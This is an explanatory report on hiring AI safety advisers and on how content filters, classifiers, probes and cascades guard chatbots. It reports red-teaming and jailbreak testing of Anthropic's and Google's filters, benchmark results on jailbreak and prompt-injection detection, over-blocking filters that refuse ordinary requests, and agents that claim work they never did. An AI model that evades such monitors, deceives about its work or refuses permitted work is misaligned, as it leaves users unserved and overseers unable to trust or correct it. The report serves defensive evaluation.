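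The American ambassador argued that the Act's "vaguely defined 'harms'" and huge fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and the opposition leader promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The worry about vagueness is especially reasonable for chatbots, because nobody has yet drawn a usable line between a warm character and one that encourages dependence. A cautious company might cut off useful conversations to avoid crossing that line. But a precise list of harms would always lag behind the products.

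There is also some doubt about who can sue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes two Australian law lecturers who expect the law to let people seek compensation for harm caused by a platform's design. Low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website, will be exempt from the duty. A small companion app may not qualify for that exemption, since it is hard to call the product low-risk.

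### What happens in a consulting engagement

Few start-ups have staff who can write an age-assurance assessment, test for grooming in Vietnamese and watch conversations at night, so they hire outside advisers. Suppose the companion company wants to launch in Australia and California and hires one. The work usually has seven steps, though many advisers sell only some of them.

The adviser first needs to know where the product will launch, which model it uses, who the users are, and whether it can run test accounts for weeks or only send single messages. The company and the adviser then agree on which harms to examine. Narrowing that list is the easiest way for the company to get a favorable report. If the contract covers only sexual content in English text, the adviser can report no problems even though the voice version encourages a user to starve herself. The first page of the report should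 list what the adviser did not examine.

The adviser next writes a policy that turns a goal such as "don't encourage self-harm" into rules that a filter or a human reviewer can apply. The rules have to cover song lyrics, accounts of recovery, and users who type only "I want to disappear". A good policy gives examples from both sides of each line and specifies what should happen in each case. A simple test is to have two reviewers label the same 200 messages. If they disagree on 40, the rules need more work, because a filter can't make up for unclear rules.

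Red-teaming then tests the product against the policy. Alice, an Israeli-founded company formerly called ActiveFence (Bar, *Why We Became Alice*, 2026), is a large provider. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) describes how Alice's researchers attack models from Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release, with malicious prompts and with tasks for agents. Many of the attacks come from Rabbit Hole, a collection Alice built while tracking fraud rings and extremist networks on consumer platforms. Thorn offers narrower red-teaming sessions on child safety. The companion company should get a list of failures ranked by severity, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce each one.

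The adviser may then set up filters by adjusting those of the company that hosts the model, adding its own, or both. Thorn offers to scan prompts and outputs for CSAM and, for companies that train models, to find it in the training data. Alice lets business customers write their own policies and simulate attacks against them. At handover, the adviser should record every setting and the reason for it. Otherwise the company will be afraid to change the filters once the adviser has gone.

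Once the product is live, the adviser can monitor it. Alice's platform monitors inputs and outputs, and Built In London's *Alice (Formerly ActiveFence)* also lists drift detection. The contract has to specify who acts on an alert and how fast. An adviser can notice at 2 a.m. that a user is describing a suicide plan, but it normally can't change the chatbot's reply or contact anyone. If the companion company's only safety manager is asleep, the conversation is recorded but nobody intervenes.

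Intelligence on new kinds of abuse keeps the earlier work up to date. Analysts follow forums where people share ways to get around filters. They also learn the code words that abusers use, and they turn what they find into new tests and filter rules. The client should ask for a dated list of these changes, because a service sold as "continuous intelligence" may provide only a monthly newsletter.

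Finally, the adviser reports to managers and helps prepare documents for regulators. For the companion company, these would include an Australian risk assessment and the Californian count of crisis referrals. Reports also need to describe flags that nobody acted on, particularly now that companies face lawsuits over flags they did not report. An adviser will be tempted to soften this part, since the person reading the report also decides whether to renew the contract.

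### Security companies are buying the advisers

Larger security companies have been buying the firms that do this work, or investing in them.

| Firm | What it does | Deal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiddler AI | Traces agents' decisions, and flags drift and made-up answers | CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy it, reportedly for $400 million |
| Dreadnode | Runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents | CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy it, reportedly for $95 million |
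| Virtue AI | Tests AI systems and protects them while they run | Fortinet bought it, as announced in August |
| Enkrypt AI | Sells AI security and compliance tools | Anaconda bought it, as announced in August |
| Alice | Red-teaming, filters and monitoring | Raised $140 million in August from investors including SentinelOne |

CrowdStrike, Fortinet and SentinelOne sell cybersecurity, while Anaconda mainly sells software for programmers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) presents the purchase as an addition to Anaconda's tools for building AI. Fortinet bought Virtue AI for its automated testing and live protection for autonomous systems, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026).

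The CrowdStrike deals are the clearest sign of where the market is going. Otto (2026) explains in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* that an AI agent with valid passwords and approved tools can still make bad decisions or claim work it never did, and that ordinary security testing won't catch this. CrowdStrike will be able to test an agent with Dreadnode, watch it with Fiddler, and stop it with a switch outside the model. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, called safety "the bigger opportunity".

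A bank that runs thousands of agents may well want all of that from one supplier, but it suits the companion company less well. Testing with a library of known attacks can show whether a stranger can trick the chatbot, but the chatbot's worst failures may happen without an attacker, when its character keeps agreeing with a lonely user. A security company that sells "AI safety" may mean protecting the client's systems more than protecting the client's users. The buyer can check by asking for a sample report and seeing how much of it covers risks to people.

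### The case for outside help, and against it

Specialists know things that a product team can't learn in a few months. A chatbot engineer is unlikely to recognise an extremist group's slang, or how an adult gradually wins a child's trust before abusing her. This knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so a small company would have to keep paying for people who study nothing else.

Advisers also learn from working with many clients. If a group finds a phrase that gets sexual role-play past one chatbot's filter, it will probably try the phrase on others. A firm that monitors twenty products can warn the other nineteen after the first attack, if its contracts let it share what it learned. This should work well against organised groups that reuse their methods, but much less well for a distressed user whose problems are specific to her.

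The strongest practical reason to hire a specialist is to handle illegal material. A company that keeps child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to tune its filter may commit a crime. Specialist tools can compare files with digital fingerprints of known images, so the company never needs its own collection. An experienced adviser will also know how to report such images and when to delete them. But the American ban on creating CSAM, even for tests, also applies to contractors. In November 2025, the British government proposed to authorise selected AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can produce such images, which shows how little testers could legally do without special permission.

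The first objection to outside advisers is that the company they assess chooses them, pays them and can replace them the next year. Financial auditors work under the same pressure, but they also have professional standards, legal liability and regulators who can ban them. AI safety advisers have little of this so far. Reputation restrains them somewhat, since a firm that approves a chatbot that then harms children will struggle to find clients, but only if the public learns which firm approved it.

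Many advisers also sell products that address the risks they identify. On one of its pages for AI companies, Thorn starts with its own survey, in which one in eight teenagers knew someone targeted with fake nudes. It warns that inaction costs far more than prevention and recommends "purpose-built detection solutions", which it sells. The survey may be sound, but an adviser that sells detection tools has little reason to conclude that a client could manage with a cheaper design change, such as removing photo uploads.

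After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of public companies from selling those clients many kinds of consulting. Illinois's audits of frontier developers will raise the same conflict of interest in 2028, because an adviser that wrote a developer's policy and set up its filters would be checking its own work if it also carried out the audit. The Illinois requirement doesn't cover the companion company, but the company can apply the same principle by hiring one firm to build its safeguards and another to test them. If it can afford only one, it should pay for the test, because its host probably supplies a basic filter already.

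Vendors' views on regulation deserve the same caution. Alice's *Generative AI Safety by Design Framework* (2023), published when the company was named ActiveFence, called local regulation "futile" and proposed that the industry regulate itself. The framework's four parts were training data, prompts, outputs and red-teaming, all areas where a vendor can sell a service. It did not cover product design, such as session limits, memory or notifications.

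Outsiders can rarely tell whether these services work, which is the hardest objection to answer. Client contracts often keep results confidential, and when vendors publish research, they tend to test other companies' products. Alice's image-safety benchmark from November 2026, for example, ran 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 image models and found that half of all outputs were unsafe. That is a good reason to buy a filter, but it doesn't show how well Alice's own filter performs. Alice's annual recurring revenue is approaching $100 million, and most frontier labs use it, but this is weak evidence that its services work because labs might buy them to satisfy a regulator.

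### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer can get much of the missing evidence by asking for it before signing. The most valuable evidence is a test on messages from the buyer's own product. Published comparisons of filters can help with a shortlist, but teenagers talking to a chatbot boyfriend don't write like the people in a standard test set. The buyer should draw a sample of real conversations, remove names, and have people with no tie to the vendor label them. It can run the vendor's filter on its own computers so that intimate messages never leave the company. Dangerous messages are rare, so a random sample may contain only a handful. The buyer can add more from its red team, as long as it reports the results for the two groups separately. It should keep all these messages from the vendor until the test, or the vendor can tune its filter to pass.

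The buyer should ask for separate error rates for each language and type of harm, because an average can hide a high error rate in one of them. Suppose a test contains 950 dangerous messages in English and 50 in Vietnamese. A filter that catches 912 of the English messages and 25 of the Vietnamese ones has an overall detection rate of about 94%, yet it misses half of the Vietnamese ones. With only 50 Vietnamese messages in the test, the true detection rate for Vietnamese could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, so the buyer should also ask for the number of examples behind every percentage. It should ask for false-positive rates in the same detail, since a filter can catch every dangerous message in a language by flagging every message in it.

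The buyer also needs the raw results, meaning each test message, the system's full reply, the filter's score and the label a person gave it. With these, the buyer can recalculate the vendor's figures, see what kinds of message get through, and repeat the test after the next model update. The buyer can also spot misleading measures. In Alice's benchmark, some models with high refusal rates still produced unsafe images, so a summary that counted only refusals would have made them look safer than they were. A vendor may reasonably object that its attack prompts are valuable and would be dangerous if leaked. The contract can restrict who sees them, but it should give the buyer's own safety staff access.

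Finally, the company should secure the right to publish the results, good or bad, without the vendor's approval. It can leave out the exact prompts and any private messages to avoid most of the risk of helping attackers. Vendors will worry that a competitor will quote a poor score out of context. A small client that lacks the bargaining power to insist should at least keep the right to show the full results to regulators and independent researchers, so that someone else can check the product.

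## How content filters work and where to place them

A buyer reading a vendor's test results also needs to know what kind of filter was tested, because different kinds fail in different ways. Some filters look for material that people have already identified as harmful, while others are trained on examples to classify new material. Running costs also matter because a filter usually runs on every message.

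### Matching known material

Specialist tools recognise known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, called hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. If the hash of an uploaded picture is on a child-protection organisation's list, the software blocks the picture. An ordinary hash matches only exact copies, but a "perceptual" hash also matches near-copies, such as the same picture at a smaller size.

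A hash match is strong evidence because it points to a particular image that someone has already reviewed. But hash matching misses everything new, including newly generated images, and it can't judge a conversation. A companion chatbot that accepts photos needs hash matching, but that won't help a user whose chatbot boyfriend encourages her to starve herself.

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words, phrases or web addresses. The software searches each message for them and acts when it finds one. This takes almost no time, and anyone can see why the filter acted. Blocklists work well for things with a fixed form, such as the address of a known "nudify" site, but badly when the risk depends on what a message means. A blocklist that includes the word "suicide" would miss a fifteen-year-old who tells the homework chatbot "I don't want to be here any more" but flag a classmate who asks about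 suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*.

Even language models can flag harmless text because it contains alarming words. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested filters on Chinese legal questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. A model with no training on such questions wrongly flagged 85 of the 238 harmless ones. After training on labelled examples, it flagged one. A blocklist can't learn to tell harmless uses of a word from harmful ones, so its matches are often more useful for prompting a closer look than for blocking.

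### Classifiers and general models as judges

A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Meta built Llama Guard, an early example released in 2023, by training an existing language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for this single task. Llama Guard receives a message or an answer and a list of harm categories, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that such filters can miss subtle harms and content in less familiar languages because they rely on fixed categories and a finite set of examples.

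Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a more recent example. It comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, it labels messages as safe, unsafe or controversial, gives a category of harm and, for answers, indicates whether the chatbot refused. Deployers can decide how to handle controversial messages. A homework help service might block them, while a tool for novelists might let them through.

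These classifiers are fast enough that a user wouldn't notice the delay. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 29 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 3 and 33 to 64 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard, depending on its size.

A company can also use a general language model as a filter. It gives the model the conversation and the relevant policy, such as its policy on self-harm, and asks whether the conversation breaks that policy. This needs no training, and the company can change the policy in an afternoon. A capable model can also use context that a small classifier may handle badly, such as the difference between a story of recovery and a plea for help.

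But checking every exchange with a general model about as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of the service, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind. Better instructions may not help much. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their original wording and found no significant improvement.

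Some filters write out their reasoning before they give a label. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, found that this tends to improve accuracy but takes time. The reasoning filters that Liu and colleagues timed took between 425 and 792 milliseconds. Both teams then trained filters to do the intermediate steps without producing text. Liu and colleagues' version took 27 to 57 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate than the filters that wrote everything out. A separate component can write an explanation when a reviewer asks for one, which is sensible because nobody will read an explanation of most checks. However, an explanation written afterwards may not give the real reason for the decision.

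### Probes

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next one. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, engineers run the model on labelled examples and adjust the weights until harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low.

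The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

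Training a probe to work while the model is still writing is difficult for two reasons. A single token can produce a high score by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training. The training labels also cover whole exchanges, although a harmful answer may begin with ordinary sentences. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to flag those openings. The team therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored highest for harm. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks in their tests, and combining them worked best.

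The main limitation of probes is that they need access to the model's activations. A developer can put a probe on its own model, and so can a firm that runs an open-weight model, but the companion company rents its model and never receives the activations. A probe also works only with the model it was built for, so a new model needs a newly trained probe.

### Where to put the filter

The same classifier can behave very differently depending on when it runs.

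| Placement | Delay | Context available | What the user sees when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Tens of milliseconds for a small classifier, or almost none if it runs alongside the model | The message, earlier conversation and files, but no answer | A notice, a helpline or an answer from another model |
| After the full answer | The time needed to write the whole answer, plus the check | The message and the complete answer | A replacement for an answer they never saw |
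| During streaming | Usually too short to notice | The message and the answer so far | An answer that stops partway |
| Before an agent's action | A pause before each action, and a longer one if a person must approve it | The request, earlier steps and the proposed action, but not its result | A request for approval, or a notice that the agent did not act |

A check before the model can prevent a harmful answer from being written, but it has to predict what the answer would be. In the fifteen-year-old's message about hurting herself, for example, the danger lies mostly in a bad reply. The check may also cover text the user didn't write. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filters on Anthropic's Fable models also examine files, search results and stored memories, so these can trigger a block too. By default, most blocked requests go to a less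 capable model, and the user sees a notice and a label showing which model wrote the answer. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

A check after the full answer has the most context, but the user can't see any of the answer until it is finished. A twelve-second wait is awkward in a chat, though acceptable for a report or a generated image. Some products show the text as it is generated and withdraw it if the check fails, but the user may have already read it.

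Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the words as the model produces them. A streaming filter checks each token or small group of tokens and can stop the answer at any point. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that receives the user's message at the same time as the chatbot, then checks every token of the answer. The standard version checks an answer only after it is finished.

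Streaming gives a filter many chances to be wrong. When *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares such filters, it counts an exchange as unsafe if the filter fires even once. Suppose a filter has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm at each token. If false alarms were independent, it would wrongly stop about 0.5% of 500-token answers. This is another reason to average scores over several tokens.

The product must also stop sending an answer when the filter flags it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that during a test of Anthropic's first streaming filter, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer. A vendor's score for the filter alone would not have revealed this error, so a buyer should test the finished product.

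When a developer's filter stops an answer partway through, the deployer has to handle the interruption. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the deployer's software receives the unfinished text, a "refusal" marker and the category of harm. The software must remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, or later requests will fail too. The refusal also arrives as a successful response, so a company that monitors only its error rate won't notice it. If the companion company ignored these instructions, a user in distress could see half a sentence and then get no reply to anything else she wrote. The company should prepare its own message for this case, with a helpline.

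Agents need a check on what they do as well as on what they write. Ramnauth and colleagues borrow shielding from robotics, where a separate layer prevents a robot from carrying out particular actions. In their design, one model proposes an action and another compares it with a set of rules. The system can then block the action, request a different one or steer the conversation elsewhere.

Fixed rules work better for actions than for conversation, because an action has definite parts such as a recipient, an amount or a file. The homework firm could let its agent email a student's own address freely and require approval for any other address. It should reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo, since people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests.

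### How cascades save money

A cascade sends every message through a cheap filter and passes only the doubtful ones to an expensive one. Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit per message and passes on 5% of messages to a second stage that costs 20 units. The average cost is

1 + (0.05 × 20) = 2 units

instead of the 20 units it would cost to run the second stage on everything. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm at this point leads only to another check. Most users never wait for the second stage.

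Filtering in two stages misses some harmful messages, partly because the second stage checks only what the first stage sends it. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful messages and the second catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. In a million messages of which 1,000 are harmful, the first stage would miss 20 harmful messages and send 50,000 messages to the second stage, including the other 980 harmful ones. The second stage would catch 931 of the 980.

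The 95% has to come from a test on messages that the first stage passed on to the second. A vendor's figure for the second filter alone could be too high or too low, because the messages that reach it aren't a typical sample. Improving the first stage has a limited effect, because even if it caught every harmful message, the pair would still catch only 95% of them.

A cascade can instead let the low-compute filter make the final decision whenever it is confident that a message is harmful or harmless. Chen tested this arrangement on messages before they reached the model, with a fast first stage running on an ordinary processor. That stage settled 123 of 130 messages by itself, and the average delay for the whole system was about 42 milliseconds. Only seven messages went to the second stage, too few to show much about how well it works in practice.

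### How Anthropic turned written rules into a filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of these methods, partly because the company published their cost and refusals along with their successes. They guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main threat is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic worried most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject and could therefore help an amateur through a long process.

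Sharma and colleagues started with a list of plain-language rules, which they call a constitution. It has categories of forbidden content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted categories matter because a filter trained only on forbidden examples may flag all chemistry.

A language model without the usual training to refuse then wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The team used another model to remove any refusals. They varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known styles of attack. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added a large pool of ordinary harmless text. Finally, they trained one classifier to judge the user's message and another to score the answer at every token. If a new danger appears, the company can add a rule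 and generate new examples without waiting for real users to supply them.

The first version of the filter resisted attack but refused too many ordinary requests to be usable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, set ten target questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 3,200. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

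An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, was far more practical. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The refusal figure rests on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The human attackers had worked on the first version, so their failure is weaker evidence for the second. Anthropic has since reported that participants in one of its public challenges found a universal jailbreak.

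### What the 2026 successor changed

The older design judged messages and answers separately, and further testing showed that it missed harm that became clear only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it in three steps. They first introduced an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer as the model writes it, taking the question into account. This more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses but cost 50% more to run.

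The second step was a cascade, in which a first stage costing about a third as much as the second screened everything and passed on roughly 10%. By the formula above, this costs on average 0.43 times as much as running the second stage on everything. Newer models and better engineering reduced the cost further. The first stage now accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so making it cheaper was the obvious next step.

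In the third step, a probe replaced the first stage. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 attack exchanges, the larger classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with another text classifier's.

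The table gives the results for each design. An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
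| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the most convincing result. Anthropic puts the added cost of the final system at about 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4, a large model, so a developer has little financial reason to leave the filter off.

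Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure of 87%, which compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%. On that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real conversations in the background. It includes everything the system would have refused, including any requests that should be refused, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

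The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. If the final system were no better than the older design, attackers would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. They would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming the attempts were independent. The tests also used different underlying models, and the target questions and rewards changed over time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

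### What happens when the rules change

Much depends on where a filter's written rules draw the line, as Anthropic's later experience with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows. Anthropic trained its cybersecurity classifiers to separate four classes of request. The filter should block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" requests, such as those for authorised break-in tests, which help both defenders and attackers. Scanning public systems is "low-risk dual use", and debugging is benign.

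Anthropic also designed the filter to block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the filter, Anthropic trained a new version that blocked that technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new version also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

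By contrast, Anthropic made its biology filter less restrictive. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which sent people asking about their own lab results to a weaker model. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to another model by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but it gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether more dangerous requests now get through.

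### Google DeepMind's probes in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced a similar problem: they wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using little compute. Their work informed the probes that now run in Gemini. The paper covers only what users send to the model, and it reports tests on prepared data, not results from live use.

Long inputs were the biggest difficulty. Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once, enough for several large programs, and a simple probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. The team chose a probe that looks for the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, which missed only 3%. Looking for peaks can also cause false alarms, and one rejected design flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much.

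The chosen probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. That comparison depends on the team's weighting, which counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is damaging. At the resulting setting, the probe missed about 9% of plainly worded attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

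Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade. The probe alone classifies cases it scores very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest, about 8% of the total. In their tests, this combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. They also say their methods do little to stop attackers who keep adapting to the filter.

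The companion company can't copy either system while it rents its model, but it has the same problem with long conversations. Its users may talk to the same character for months, and a filter that did well on single messages may do much worse on a long conversation. The company should ask any vendor how long its test conversations were.

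## Choosing a filter and setting its threshold

The companion company has dozens of filters to choose from, and most come with a default setting that someone else chose. A sound procedure has six steps: writing the policy, building a labelled test set from the product's own traffic, comparing candidates on it, setting a threshold for each harm, running the filter without letting it act, and then letting it act. Relying on a published ranking instead would save weeks, but the top-ranked filter can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags.

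### Preparing the policy and the test set

The policy comes first because it defines what the filter should flag. A filter has its own categories, which may not match the company's rules. The companion company lets verified adults flirt with their characters, so a filter that flags every flirtation may work as designed and still conflict with the policy. The company should list each of its rules beside the filter category that covers it and note which rules have none. A rule against encouraging users to drop their friends probably won't have a matching category.

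The company can use the same test set that it would use to check a vendor's claims, but the set needs enough harmful messages. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the company would have to label about 200,000 random messages to find 200. It can instead search user reports, look for phrases that suggest harm, and read whatever any of the candidate filters flags. This method makes every filter look better than it is, because the test leaves out harmful messages that all the filters miss, unless a user report or phrase search finds them. Adding messages from the red team helps to correct this.

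Two hundred harmful examples of each kind is a reasonable start. If a filter catches 180 of them, its true detection rate is probably between 85% and 93%, which is precise enough to reject a bad filter but not to separate two good ones. The company should collect far more harmless messages than harmful ones. It should also collect harmless messages that the filter is likely to flag by mistake, such as crime fiction, song lyrics and accounts of recovery, and keep them out of the main sample, where they would make the false-positive rate look worse than it is in ordinary use.

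Finally, the company should split the set in two. It can use one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it, since a threshold tuned on particular messages will look better on those messages than on new ones. Both halves should include long conversations.

### What BELLS-O found

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest published comparison for drawing up a shortlist, and none of the researchers sells filters. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised filters, trained only to detect harmful text or attacks. The others were general language models given a one-line instruction to classify each message as harmful or not.

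The team measured detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost, and chose not to combine them into one score. A filter that catches 95% of harmful messages but takes three seconds and costs a dollar per check cannot replace one that catches 90% in a tenth of a second for a tenth of a cent.

| What the filter must detect | Test material |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,100 harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. People wrote some, other test sets supplied some, and a model generated the rest. |
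| Harmful answers | 1,000 harmful exchanges and 300 harmless ones, with answers from a model without safety training |
| Jailbreaks | 6,406 prompts that disguise 720 ordinary and harmful requests with 13 techniques, 9,069 that layer several tricks, and 3,574 from two public collections |
| Prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in text to take over a model | 2,228 prompts from two public collections |

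AI-generated test prompts can favour a filter related to the model that wrote them. A modified Mistral model had written part of the test, and in the first run a small Mistral model scored about 97%, suspiciously far ahead of its rivals. After the team had an unrelated model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. Buyers should therefore ask which model wrote a vendor's test examples.

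These are some of the results for harmful requests.

| System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
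| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

The differences between the top three could be chance. The best specialised filters matched the best general models, and the typical specialised filter was about five times faster. Part of that speed advantage arose because the team ran many specialised filters on its own machines, with no network delay. Among systems it reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast. Cost depended mostly on volume. Qwen3Guard cost $0.13 per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time but less than half a cent in large batches, so a busy service can run it much more cheaply per request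 than one with little traffic.

The companion company should check how well each filter catches self-harm requests, as well as its overall average. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of harmful requests overall but only about 67% of those about self-harm. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, caught 38% of the self-harm requests, Qwen3Guard caught 91%, and Ministral caught 96%. The category has 100 prompts, so the gap between Qwen3Guard and Ministral may be due to chance. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 38% of requests involving scams and psychological manipulation.

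A general model's score also depends on its instructions. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of the messages correctly with the one-line instruction and 86.1% with a longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer one. The table may therefore understate how accurate some general models can be, and a company that uses one should try several wordings on its own test set.

### Harmless messages that look like attacks

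The results changed sharply on jailbreaks. When Waibl and colleagues phrased harmless requests the way attackers do, the median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the real attacks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless prompts, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Waibl and colleagues think many specialised filters react to how an attack looks rather than what the user wants.

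A vendor could fairly object to that scoring, because someone who asks for a cookie recipe inside an elaborate jailbreak may be testing the system's defences, and a security team might want to know. But the companion company's customers innocently ask the model to play someone else, a technique attackers also use. The median specialised detector flagged 70% of harmless prompts that used role-play, invented authority and similar devices, and a filter like that would make the company's product unusable.

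Two specialised detectors did best at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models were at a disadvantage because they were instructed to look for harm, not hidden commands. This result matters more to a firm whose chatbot reads web pages or email than to one whose chatbot only talks with users.

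BELLS-O covers only single-turn conversations and includes no agents or real traffic. Its content tests are almost entirely in English and leave out borderline cases, which cause many of the disputes in practice. BELLS-O ran the jailbreak tests only once, and developers have since replaced several of the general models.

Even a filter that does well on one set of single messages may do worse on another. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 13 other public datasets. Qwen3Guard missed 46% of the harmful messages on average, compared with about 5% in BELLS-O. Many of the 13 datasets contain injections and attempts to extract data, which are unlike the plain requests on which Qwen3Guard led.

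### Coverage and confidence

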